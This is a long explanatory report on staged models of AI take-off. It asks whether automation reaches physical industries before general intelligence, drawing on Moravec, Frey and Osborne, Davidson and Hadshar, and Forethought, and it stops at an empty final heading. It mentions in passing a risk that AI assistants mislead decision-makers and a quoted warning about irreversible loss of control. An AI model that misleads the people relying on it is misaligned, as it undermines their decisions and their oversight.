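# Staged models of AI take-off: does automation spread through physical industries before general intelligence?

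## What a staged account of AI take-off claims

AI take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from noticeably affecting the economy or research to transforming them. AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-run prospects of AI, similarly describes it as a passage from small to overwhelming influence in the world. A staged account of take-off is a forecast of the order in which machines take over different kinds of work, and of where in that sequence artificial general intelligence arrives.

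Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all the work a person could do remotely by computer. Physical industries are the sectors whose output depends on moving or shaping matter: manufacturing, transport, warehousing, mining, farming and construction. In a physical-first account, machines largely take over these industries before AGI exists, as in the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast of successive generations of more capable robots. In a cognitive-first account, AI takes over cognitive work first, especially AI research, and physical industries follow. In mixed accounts, machines take over some physical industries early and others late.

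### Two feedback loops

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress that AI systems cause by doing AI research. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). He imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Current definitions require less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for any dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They judge that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for such an explosion, but that newer systems are probably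 getting close.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone. A better AI system can be used for further research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. This matters for a staged account because a software loop needs no new factories or robots, and could in principle start before physical industry has changed much.

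The physical counterpart of the intelligence explosion is the industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more and better automated factories and robots, which in turn build more. The term comes from Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They sketch three stages and expect the process to begin after the intelligence explosion. It requires machines that can collectively do every task involved in making more machines. A country could therefore automate its lorries, mines and farms without an industrial explosion if people still did some essential part of building the equipment. Growth of this kind is usually measured by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years.

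"Explosion" does not imply growth without limit in either case. Some mathematical models of AI improvement reach infinity at a finite date, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real AI progress to follow them that far.

### Four claims that can fail separately

The physical-first account is really a bundle of four claims:

1. Automation reaches sectors one after another.
2. Physical sectors come early in the sequence, ahead of most cognitive work.
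3. Social upheaval follows while AGI is still absent.
4. AGI comes last.

Any of these claims could be false while others hold. Sectors would not automate one after another if a single advance, such as a robot controller good enough for many kinds of machine, opened farms, warehouses and building sites to automation within the same few years. Nor would they if automation spread through every sector in parallel but remained partial in all of them. Sectors could also automate in sequence with the physical ones last, for example programming, then bookkeeping, then legal work, then haulage.

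The prediction of upheaval is a further claim, because physical automation could come early and cause little upheaval if the change were slow enough for drivers and machinists to retire rather than lose their jobs. Upheaval could also come on schedule from the automation of offices, with factories hardly touched. AGI could come last even if physical industry had not led the way, for instance if clerical work were automated first, factories second and scientific research last.

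Each piece of evidence therefore has to be weighed against the specific claim it bears on. A steady rise in warehouse robots would support the claim that physical sectors are automated early, but it wouldn't narrow down when AGI will arrive.

### Capability order and adoption order

"First" has two meanings in these forecasts. The capability order is the sequence in which machines become able to do kinds of work, and the adoption order is the sequence in which people start using them for it. Suppose a driverless lorry handles every road as safely as a human driver but either costs more than the driver's wages or has no licence to operate. Automation has then reached haulage in the capability order but not yet in the adoption order.

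According to *Beyond chatbots* (2025), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, the Japanese robot maker Fanuc has operated a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001 in which robots assemble other robots around the clock, without lights, heating or human supervision. Yet physical work in general is still done by a mixture of people and specialised robots, as Davidson and Hadshar observe. Slow adoption may explain part of this gap, but part of it is surely due to limits on what robots can do. A plant that makes one family of products in surroundings built for robots does not prove that machines could run a shoe factory, let alone a building site.

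In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) draw a finer distinction between three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then is deployed in widely used products, and then measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between stages can be long, as in American manufacturing, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They can also be short, since software spreads over existing networks, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different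 things.

AI could become capable of cognitive work first, yet be adopted first in physical work. It might be able to do most of a solicitor's or an auditor's work years before robots can cope with a quarry. But the law might still require a human to sign the audit, while the quarry's owner could use any machines that worked on private land. Someone looking only at employment figures would then wrongly conclude that AI had become capable of physical work first.

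### How the definition of AGI can settle the order

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or closely related thresholds. Some of the differences between them determine whether automation spreads through physical industries before AGI, regardless of the evidence about robots.

| AGI means AI that can do... | Does it include physical work? | What follows for the order |
|---|---|---|
| nearly all AI research and development | No | AGI can arrive with every factory still fully staffed |
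| essentially all remote work | No | Physical automation may come before or after AGI |
| most economically valuable work | Depends on what "most" covers | The order depends on where the line falls |
| every job | Yes | AGI cannot come before machines able to do physical jobs |

If AGI means machines that can do every job, "AGI comes last" is true by definition, but only as a claim about what machines can do. Such machines might exist in a laboratory long before anyone had built enough of them to staff the world's factories, so AGI could still come before widespread physical automation.

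This report uses the remote-work definition because it doesn't settle whether physical automation or AGI comes first. This definition has an unclear boundary too, because people can already steer some machines over a video link. If that counts as remote work, AGI would be able to operate any equipment that a person can operate from a distance. It would still lack the equipment itself, and it couldn't do the hands-on work that nobody can do remotely.

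Similar-sounding questions about AI can produce forecasts decades apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning roughly machines that outperform people at every task, by 2047. For "full automation of labour", the median was 2116. Two forecasters who disagree about whether AGI or the automated factory comes first may therefore be using different definitions.

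### How fast is a take-off?

Speed raises the same difficulties. AI Impacts reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, called a take-off slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. It also notes that the criteria for saying a take-off has happened are generally ambiguous, so it is unclear when to start and stop timing one.

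The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano avoided the problem by measuring world output. He defines a take-off as slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output doubles in about 23 years at growth of 3% a year, in four years at about 19%, and in one year at 100%. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because any four years that included the one-year doubling would themselves contain a doubling. Growth of 12%, 16%, 22% and 30% in successive years, followed by a year of 100%, would count as slow, but a jump from steady 3% growth to 100% would not. Even a slow take-off in this sense is very quick by ordinary standards, and Bostrom would have called a take-off of several years moderate.

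In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow take-off was more likely. He reasoned that a somewhat worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already transform the world. The claim that upheaval arrives before AGI needs something like this argument. Critics answer that a system just short of the necessary generality might have very little economic effect, as a bridge that stops just short of the far bank carries no traffic. People who expect a gradual take-off do not necessarily expect a safe one. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Christiano as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

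Output is also a lagging measure. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely changes total output. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI accounts for 2 of 100 units of output and grows tenfold every year, while the other 98 units grow by 3% a year. Total output rises from 100 to 121 after one year and 304 after two. By Christiano's test that is a fast take-off, although the AI sector grew at a constant rate.

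In a 2023 model, Tom Davidson, co-author of *The Industrial Explosion*, measured take-off as the time from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could readily perform 100% of them. This measures capability, whereas Christiano's definition captures only what people have put to use. Davidson guessed that the rise in capability would take about three years, but that actual deployment would take about ten to go from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks, provided the AI did what its makers intended.

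Davidson's measure also counts only cognitive tasks. If robots took over every farm and mine but office work could not yet be automated, take-off would not have begun by his measure. World output would reflect the change, but a total cannot show which sector was automated first. Neither definition of speed can therefore test the claim that physical industries are automated first without separate evidence on the sectors themselves.

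### Why the order matters

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) that the order of AI-driven changes matters for how people prepare. Early changes affect who holds power, what tools people have and how they think about AI, which alters how useful it is to prepare for later changes. Forethought illustrates this with three hypothetical paths.

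In the silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. AGI then arrives in a society much like today's, with the same institutions making decisions. Forethought thinks that, on this path, it would make sense to prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to prepare a coordinated slowdown, while leaving many other problems until superintelligent AI could help with them.

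In the turbocharged economy, AI systems that can carry out increasingly ambitious tasks drive growth across many sectors. Large numbers of people lose their jobs, and research speeds up but still needs humans. The intelligence explosion comes later, when AI would be a much larger political issue and quite different groups might be in power. Plans that require serious political will are more realistic at that point, but there is also a greater risk that governments cannot keep up with private companies. Legal and technical rules for AI agents of roughly human ability would be worth developing early.

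On Forethought's "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. If this goes well, decision-makers would understand their situation far better than anyone can today, and ambitious international coordination might become feasible. The risk is that their AI assistants mislead them. Preparing would mean finding ways to measure which tools deserve trust, and putting less weight on plans that assume collective decisions will be made as they are today.

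These are illustrations, and Forethought attaches no probabilities to them. It argues that the silent path gets too much attention, partly because it is the easiest to picture, and that it deserves less because technologies rarely advance in large jumps. It also suggests that people could change the order by investing in some technologies ahead of others. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, Forethought cautions that the transformations will probably overlap and build continuously, so their sequence depends on when each one crosses some chosen threshold.

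The physical-first account is separate from these three. It most resembles the turbocharged economy, but robots do more of the early work. If the physical-first account is right, the public will see AGI coming, because driverless freight and factories without workers will have been in the news for years. Governments will also have had practice in dealing with displaced workers. On the silent path, AGI could be near even while the world was still full of human drivers and bricklayers.

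## Forecasts that put physical industries first

Hans Moravec, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, published several versions of one forecast from 1991 to 2008. He predicted that general-purpose robots would spread through factories, warehouses and homes while they were still no smarter than lizards, and that machines able to reason like people would follow a few decades later.

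He expected robots to improve in roughly the order in which animal brains evolved. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, gave each stage about a decade:

- 2000 to 2010: Robots with about the brainpower of a reptile follow fixed programs. They start in factories and later become cheap enough for some homes. Their jobs include light assembly, weeding, earthmoving and fetching stock in warehouses.
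- 2010 to 2020: Robots learn by trial and error, like small mammals. Each step of a program has several alternatives, and a collision makes the robot less likely to repeat its recent choices. A robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef gradually learns to use its other hand.
- 2020 to 2030: Robots about as clever as monkeys carry a simulation of their surroundings and rehearse a job in it many times before they start.
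- 2030 to 2040: Engineers connect these robots to reasoning programs, which other AI researchers have been improving all along. The combination has most of the abilities of a person.

In later versions he compared the first two generations to a lizard and a mouse.

Moravec wrote little about which industries would go first, because a universal robot, like a personal computer, is one machine that can run many programs. He also did not expect the main upheaval to come before AGI. In *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), he tied the "fundamental restructuring of our society" to the humanlike generation of robots, when whole companies would operate without human employees or investors. He therefore agreed with the physical-first account only in expecting robots to do a great deal of physical work early on and human-level intelligence to come last.

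### From the retina to the brain

Moravec based his timetable on the growth of computing power, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). To estimate how much a human mind would need, he started from the retina, because scientists understood its circuits unusually well.

Moravec explained in Scientific American that the retina detects edges or movement in about a million small regions of an image, about ten times a second in each, for a total of 10 million detections a second. He knew from his work on robot vision that a program needs at least 100 instructions for a similar detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

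The human brain weighs about 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the retina's image-processing tissue, which weighs about 0.02 grams. If every gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of this tissue, estimated at 1,000 MIPS for the whole retina, the brain's computing is equivalent to 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million. In 1991 he had multiplied the same retina figure by only 10,000, so his estimate for the brain was a tenth as large.

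A home computer in 2008 ran at about 10,000 MIPS, so it had to become 10,000 times more powerful. That takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 20 years if power doubles every 18 months and 27 years if it doubles every two years. Moravec therefore allowed 20 or 30 years for the hardware and expected human-level robots by 2040.

The step from the retina to the brain is the least certain part of the calculation. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) calls it "a risky extrapolation". But computing power was growing exponentially, so if the brain needed ten times more than Moravec estimated, the hardware would arrive only five to seven years later.

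A larger assumption was that software would keep up with hardware. Moravec argued that natural intelligence had evolved in small steps, each producing a viable animal, and that engineers could follow the same path without any great theoretical insight. He said he would be proved wrong if people found skills that robots could not copy even after computers had matched the power of the whole brain. In 2008 he saw no sign of such skills.

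Computers have now roughly reached that level. A single high-end AI processor can perform more than 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, although these are not quite the general-purpose instructions that Moravec counted. Robots still cannot do most household chores in an unfamiliar home, so computing power alone was a poor guide to when useful robots would arrive. The delay doesn't show that brains have some ability that computers must lack, since the software may simply be late.

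### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's forecast may seem odd given his best-known observation, Moravec's paradox. The paradox is that formal reasoning is hard for people but easy for machines, while perception and movement are effortless for people but hard for machines.

The early experiments had surprised researchers. By 1965 computers could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems. But when research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The gap remained two decades later. Moravec noted that his university had built computers that played chess as well as the world's top 100 players, but a robot able to find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

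Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain have become very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not especially good at it. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was roughly a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

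Moravec partly accepted that cognitive work would be automated first. In 2000 he wrote that computers might soon automate most of people's "informational needs" while construction, repair, cleaning and transport remained in human hands. But he still expected robots to take over much of that physical work before any machine had a human-level mind, because a useful robot needs far less than a human brain. In 2008 he estimated that the brainpower of a guppy, a small aquarium fish, would be enough to guide a robot around unfamiliar buildings. He thought a human mind required ten thousand times as much.

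Sales of each product would then pay for developing the next. Self-guiding industrial vehicles would lead to robot vacuum cleaners, then to cleaning robots with arms, and eventually to machines that could do almost any simple chore. Developers would also learn from each product what to improve in the next.

Moravec also believed that reasoning programs needed robots. The programs of his day had no common sense, and a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it contained no information about what a bicycle was. A robot that worked in kitchens would need a detailed simulation of knives, taps and cupboards, and a reasoning program could use this simulation to connect its symbols to real things. On this view, robots would have to learn about the physical world before AI could think like a person.

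Language models have weakened this part of his case by learning a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, without robots to gather it. However, the idea that AI needs a body persists. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *China's Embodied AI* that China has embraced AI in robots, drones and vehicles as a critical route to AGI, whereas many scientists and large companies in the United States and Europe consider language models the most promising route. Even if the Chinese approach is right, physical industries need not be automated first. A few thousand robots in laboratories and pilot factories might provide the necessary experience long before robots replace most farmhands or builders.

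### How Moravec's dates turned out

Moravec gave different dates in different versions of his forecast, so judging its accuracy requires specifying the version. His early-2000s talk *Robots* put the first universal robots ten years later than his articles of 2000 and 2008 did.

| Version | First universal robots | Computing power they need | Human-level machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 article | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | 2030–2040 |
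| 2000 article | perhaps by 2010 | 5,000 MIPS | no date, but enough computing power in two or three decades |
| Early 2000s talk | 2020 | tens of thousands of MIPS | by mid-century |
| 2008 article | perhaps by 2010 | 20,000 MIPS | 2040 |

Over 17 years, his estimate of the computing power a simple universal robot would need rose twentyfold, yet in 2008 he still thought such robots might appear within two years. They had not appeared by 2010, or by 2020, the later date given in the talk. The 1991 version predicted trainable robots of the mouselike generation between 2010 and 2020, but these did not become common workers either.

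Moravec had seen first-hand why robots that worked in the laboratory failed to sell. In 2008 only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were in use worldwide. Most followed wires buried in factory floors, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install. Newer models could navigate by walls and doorways, but an expert had to program every route. Customers also wanted a robot to work for six months without trouble, and they rejected machines that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs.

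Moravec's commercial sequence did begin. His company Seegrid had sold a dozen warehouse robots by late 2007, each of which could learn a route from a single guided walk, and robot vacuum cleaners became a mass-market product. Moravec had expected vacuum cleaner sales to lead to household robots with arms, but they did not. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Its value had fallen from $3.56 billion in 2021 to about $140 million. The company's troubles had other causes, including Amazon's decision in 2024 not to buy it, but the Roomba had not set off the spiral of investment that Moravec described.

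Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, once predicted that robots would be everywhere. The Deccan Herald reports that he now doubts that general-purpose humanoid robots will enter homes soon, and thinks they are not safe enough to work around people.

The date Moravec predicted for human-level machines has not yet arrived and may prove roughly right. If it does, it will be for reasons he did not foresee, because he thought robots would have to come first, and machine reasoning has advanced well ahead of them.

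### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and engineer Michael Osborne reached a partly similar order using data about jobs. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated how susceptible 702 American occupations were to automation by computers and computer-controlled machines.

They first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label the 70 occupations they were most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if current technology could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if it could not.

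They then described every occupation by nine ratings from O*NET, a database of jobs developed for the US Department of Labor. Each rating stood for something that engineers still found difficult to automate:

- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
- Creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

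For example, screwing in a light bulb counts as requiring a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery a high level.

Finally, Frey and Osborne trained a program to predict the label from the ratings. The program gives each occupation a score *f*, which can be any positive or negative number, and converts it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

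A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. The scores were estimated with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes occupations with similar ratings should have similar scores. Unlike a weighted sum of the nine ratings, it can capture cases where one rating matters only when another is high.

To check the method, they trained it on a random half of the 70 labelled occupations, tested it on the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. The average AUC was 0.894, which means that the method ranked an occupation labelled automatable as more automatable than one labelled not automatable about 89% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a simple linear model scored 0.827.

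That is a good result, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own opinions. The program could correct a label that clashed with the others, but if the whole group misjudged what machines could do in warehouses, it would learn the same mistake and apply it to every similar job.

Frey and Osborne then extended the method to all 702 occupations. They found that 47% of American employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7, which they called high risk. Another 19% fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% fell below 0.3. They suggested that the high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two".

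### Two waves and a plateau

Frey and Osborne read these results as two waves of automation separated by a "technological plateau". In the early wave, machines replace most transport, logistics, production, office and administrative workers, along with many people in sales, services and construction. Progress then slows because robots struggle with irregular objects and awkward places, so machines take over installation, maintenance and repair jobs gradually. Managers, scientists, teachers, artists and most health workers come last, once machines have acquired creative and social intelligence.

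This only partly supports the physical-first order. Lorry drivers and machine operators are replaced early and scientists late, which fits the idea that AGI comes after much physical automation. But clerks are replaced at the same time as drivers, and electricians and mechanics later than both. The split is between routine and less routine work, and each group includes both physical and cognitive jobs.

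The ratings also show that the model put so many physical jobs early largely because they required little creativity or social skill. High-risk occupations required more manual dexterity than low-risk ones, with an average rating of 36 against 22, but much less originality (32 against 51) and persuasion (32 against 48). Yet Frey and Osborne also wrote that engineers were unlikely to solve the problems of perception and manipulation fully within a decade or two.

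They reconciled these two views by pointing out that an employer can change the work to suit the machine. The assembly line turned a craftsman's varied job into simple repeated movements. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could read their position from them. Builders can make parts of a house in a factory, which has a fixed layout and is sheltered from the weather. This is a good argument for early automation in some physical industries, and it explains why factories and warehouses are easier to automate than homes. The argument is much weaker for repairs, because a plumber has to work in the customer's kitchen as it is.

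The evidence for the plateau itself is weak. Frey and Osborne attributed it to the physical demands of medium-risk jobs, but high-risk jobs had similar demands. Average manual dexterity was 34 in the medium group and 36 in the high group, and finger dexterity was 39 and 40. Only cramped work space fit their explanation, averaging 37 in the medium group and 31 in the high group, and ratings within each group varied by much more than that difference.

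Some of the middle group may be an artifact of the method. Frey and Osborne set up the Gaussian process to return a probability of one half for any occupation very unlike its training examples, which were the occupations they found easiest to label. A middling score can therefore mean either that a job is moderately hard to automate or that it was too unlike the training examples for the model to give an informative estimate.

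### Why a probability is not a date

Frey and Osborne wrote that their scale of probabilities could serve as "a rough timeline", with the jobs most likely to be automated going first. But a probability of 0.9 measures confidence that an occupation belongs with the ones labelled automatable, not how soon it will be automated. Similarly, a 90% chance of rain this month and a 50% chance of snow does not imply that the rain will come first.

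To turn the probabilities into dates, one would need to know how quickly engineers will overcome each obstacle, how much the resulting machines will cost compared with workers, and how regulators and the public will respond. Frey and Osborne left out all of these factors because they estimated technical capability rather than adoption. In their section on limitations, they said that they made no attempt to predict how many jobs would actually disappear or how many years the obstacles would last, which is hard to reconcile with the timeline and the phrase "a decade or two".

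The model also treats each occupation as something machines can do entirely or not at all. In practice, a firm may automate half of a clerk's tasks and give the clerk other work, or employ fewer clerks.

The window of a decade or two ends between 2023 and 2033, so the forecast cannot be fully judged for some years. But the obstacles to automation have not been overcome in the order Frey and Osborne expected. They argued that legal writing and lorry driving would soon be automated, but persuasion would not. As evidence that social intelligence would remain hard to automate, they cited chatbots that failed to pass for human in an annual competition. Language models now draft legal documents and hold fluent conversations on almost any subject, while people still drive nearly all lorries. Frey and Osborne also expected cheap general-purpose robots to speed up robot sales, and gave the example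 of Baxter, a $22,000 machine that workers could teach by guiding its arms. Baxter's maker, Rethink Robotics, closed in 2018.

### Driverless vehicles as the way in

Some forecasters think transport will automate ahead of other physical industries. In *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* (2017), the think tank RethinkX predicted that within ten years of regulators approving driverless vehicles, fleets of electric robotaxis would account for 95% of the miles that Americans travel by car. Because a robotaxi could work almost continuously, while a private car stands idle for most of the day, RethinkX expected robotaxi rides to cost much less than owning a car and people to switch quickly as a result.

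Experience casts doubt on the argument's assumption that a company with a working driverless car can soon supply enough of them. In 1995 an experimental car from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States and drove itself for more than 95% of the way, using a computer of only 25 MIPS. In 2010 Google announced that it had built fully autonomous cars. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers, but Brooks describes their number as tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco alone. He thinks getting something to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. For RethinkX's forecast to come true by 2030, the number of robotaxis would have to grow extraordinarily fast.

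Driverless cars, even if they came late, would certainly help to automate other vehicles. Frey and Osborne thought that tractors, forklifts and cargo-handling vehicles would follow soon, and the same cameras, maps and software are useful in a mine or a port. Driverless cars would probably help less with picking fruit, laying bricks or sewing shirts, because these jobs consist of touching things in exactly the right way, while a driver's main task is to avoid touching anything. A company with driverless lorries could therefore still need people to load them.

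### *Android Dreams*

The most detailed recent forecast of this kind is *Android Dreams* (2025), an essay by someone who formerly worked on Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus and at the start-up Dyna Robotics. The essay predicts that AI-controlled robots will account for half of world GDP by 2045, and tells the story through invented companies. Its central milestone is embodied general intelligence (EGI), roughly a robot's ability to do most human tasks as well as an average person in a place new to it.

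The order of events depends on how companies get data. Language models learned from text on the internet, but no comparable store of data exists for robots. According to the essay, the largest collection of robot actions is less than 0.01% the size of a leading language model's training data. Each era begins with a cheaper way to get robot data.

From 2026 to 2030, companies collect data by having people operate robots remotely or wear frames (exoskeletons) that record their movements. This is expensive, so it pays only for simple jobs with little variation, such as sorting packages and folding hotel towels. The first robots work at 80% of human performance and improve on the job. By 2030 the leading company has more than 100,000 of them at work.

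In an overlapping era from 2027 to 2032, other companies film ordinary workers, using a few $75 cameras per worker, and train humanoid robots on the recordings. Factories and farms come first, then mining and construction, which are harder. Each new job still requires its own recordings.

The essay predicts that from 2031 to 2045, researchers will learn to train robots on huge amounts of general video. EGI will arrive, and robots will move into services, healthcare, education and finally the home. A post announcing the essay, reproduced in *Research Notes*, dates EGI to 2031 and predicts that robots will outnumber people by 2045.

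The essay also describes an industrial explosion, in which robots learn to make actuators, the motorised joints that move a robot's limbs, and so make robots cheaper. The author estimates that actuators account for 30–50% of a robot's cost and that human labour accounts for about 60% of an actuator's cost. Removing all of that labour would therefore cut the cost of a robot by between 18% and 30%. That saving would be useful but too small to cause an explosion by itself, so most of the growth would have to come from elsewhere. The author relies on costs falling by 20% each time production doubles, and expects the self-reinforcing loop to take 10–15 years to get going.

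Upheaval comes early in this story. By the humanoid era, automation has displaced nearly 10% of Americans, who demand a basic income and heavy taxes on robot companies. Some workers refuse to let cameras record them because they know robots will soon take their jobs. The displaced include office workers as well as manual workers, so physical automation is not the only cause of the upheaval. Unemployment approaches 90% only after EGI.

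*Android Dreams* predicts that robots will take over a few physical tasks before AGI and most of physical industry after it, so it is less of a physical-first account than it appears. In its scenario, researchers working on computer agents overcome the last barrier to human-level "virtual" AI in 2029 by developing a form of long-term memory that lets a system keep learning. By the remote-work definition, that is AGI. At that point robots are sorting packages and have begun to enter factories and farms, but most mines, building sites and homes still depend on people. The same memory system then helps make robots general-purpose.

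Few of the essay's predicted dates have passed, but its pace is ambitious. If the world had 10 million robots in 2030, their number would have to double nearly ten times in fifteen years, or about once every 18 months, to exceed a human population of about 9 billion by 2045. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the most recent doubling took six years. Companies have also made bold promises. In January 2026, Elon Musk said Tesla would start selling Optimus robots to the public by the end of 2027, according to Fortune.

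### Automation without a leading sector

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, describes automation task by task without giving physical industries any priority. Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which a growing collection of AI systems each perform a limited service, such as translating a text, designing a component or controlling a machine. Some services would develop new ones. Together they could eventually do any task people wanted done, although no single system would need to be a general-purpose agent with goals of its own.

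Research and development is central to Drexler's model because every new service has to be designed, trained and tested. Automating parts of that work would speed up everything else, including robotics. But whether a haulage service or a bookkeeping service appeared first would depend on how difficult each was to build and how much people would pay for it.

The model also makes it harder to claim that AGI comes last. If general ability belongs to the whole collection of services, AGI may not arrive on any particular day. It would exist once the services covered essentially all remote work, and physical industries could be at any stage of automation by then.

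## Arguments that cognitive work is automated first

An undated post from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, gives an early version of the argument that cognitive work will be automated before physical industries. Like Moravec, its author thought that a robot housemaid needed less intelligence than a robot rocket scientist. But computing power was getting exponentially cheaper, unlike robot bodies. For a while, computers might therefore replace office workers while manual workers remained cheaper than a capable humanoid robot.

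That argument is about cost, so it concerns only the adoption order. Later authors argue that cognitive work also comes first in the capability order.

### Range, data and friction

Davidson and Hadshar give three reasons why cognitive tasks are easier to automate than physical ones. First, cognitive tasks are less varied, particularly in AI research. Second, people leave far more data about how they do them, in documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. Third, cognitive tasks are entirely virtual, which avoids many practical difficulties, such as dropped parts and worn-out motors.

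These reasons fit AI research better than cognitive work in general. AI researchers mostly read, write code and run experiments on computers, but cognitive work also includes varied tasks such as teaching algebra, negotiating contracts and auditing hospitals. Some physical jobs, by contrast, are quite narrow. For example, a lorry driver in a quarry may follow the same road all day.

Much more data exists for cognitive work than for robots, but documents usually record the result of work and not how it was done. A finished contract doesn't show which clauses the lawyers argued about. Companies can also pay people to produce robot data, as they do in *Android Dreams*, and robots generate more of it as they work. The shortage of robot data is a good reason to expect robots later, but we can't infer the length of the delay from it.

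Software can also be slow to improve when it has to learn from the outside world. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss this problem in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A travel-booking agent, like a driverless car, has to learn from real failures. Collecting them takes time, and customers may not want to be test subjects. An AI system that does AI research can learn from experiments inside a data centre, without involving customers.

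Davidson and Hadshar also expect the industrial explosion to be slower than the intelligence explosion. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained it, but manufacturing millions of humanoid robots would take years even if the design were perfect. They add that AI technology is improving faster than robots. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while they guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. That range is too wide to prove much, since robots at the fast end would be improving faster than chips. The argument about copying is much stronger, but it concerns how fast robots spread, not when they become capable.

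Nobody has a well-supported estimate of the gap between the automation of cognitive work and that of physical work. The blog Second Thoughts defines AGI on the assumption that capable robots will follow within a few years of AI that can do most knowledge work. Its author defends this assumption mainly by intuition, citing recent progress in robot hardware and software.

### From directed workers to robot factories

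Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages, in what they describe as a rough research note:

- **AI-directed human labour.** Workers carry phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones. AI watches them, advises each person in real time, improves the way whole factories run and coordinates large projects.
- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Once people are working about as efficiently as they can, demand for still more labour drives the development of robots that can replace them.
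- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls this stage "atomically precise manufacturing".

The first stage requires no new robots, which is why Davidson and Hadshar think it will probably come first. Office workers whose skills had lost their value would take jobs in factories and on building sites, so employment there could rise after AI had taken over cognitive work, whereas the physical-first account predicts a fall.

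The change to robot factories would be gradual, with people keeping the tasks at which they had the greatest advantage until robots were better at everything. Davidson and Hadshar think many early robots may be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies. Later, engineers could redesign the robots and the equipment together. The number of robots might at first double about once a year.

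The case for nanotechnology is that small things reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in number within hours. However, bacteria cannot build machines such as lathes, and nobody has made an artificial machine that both reproduces like a bacterium and manufactures useful goods. This stage is much more speculative than the other two, but the order of those two does not depend on it.

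### The tenfold estimate

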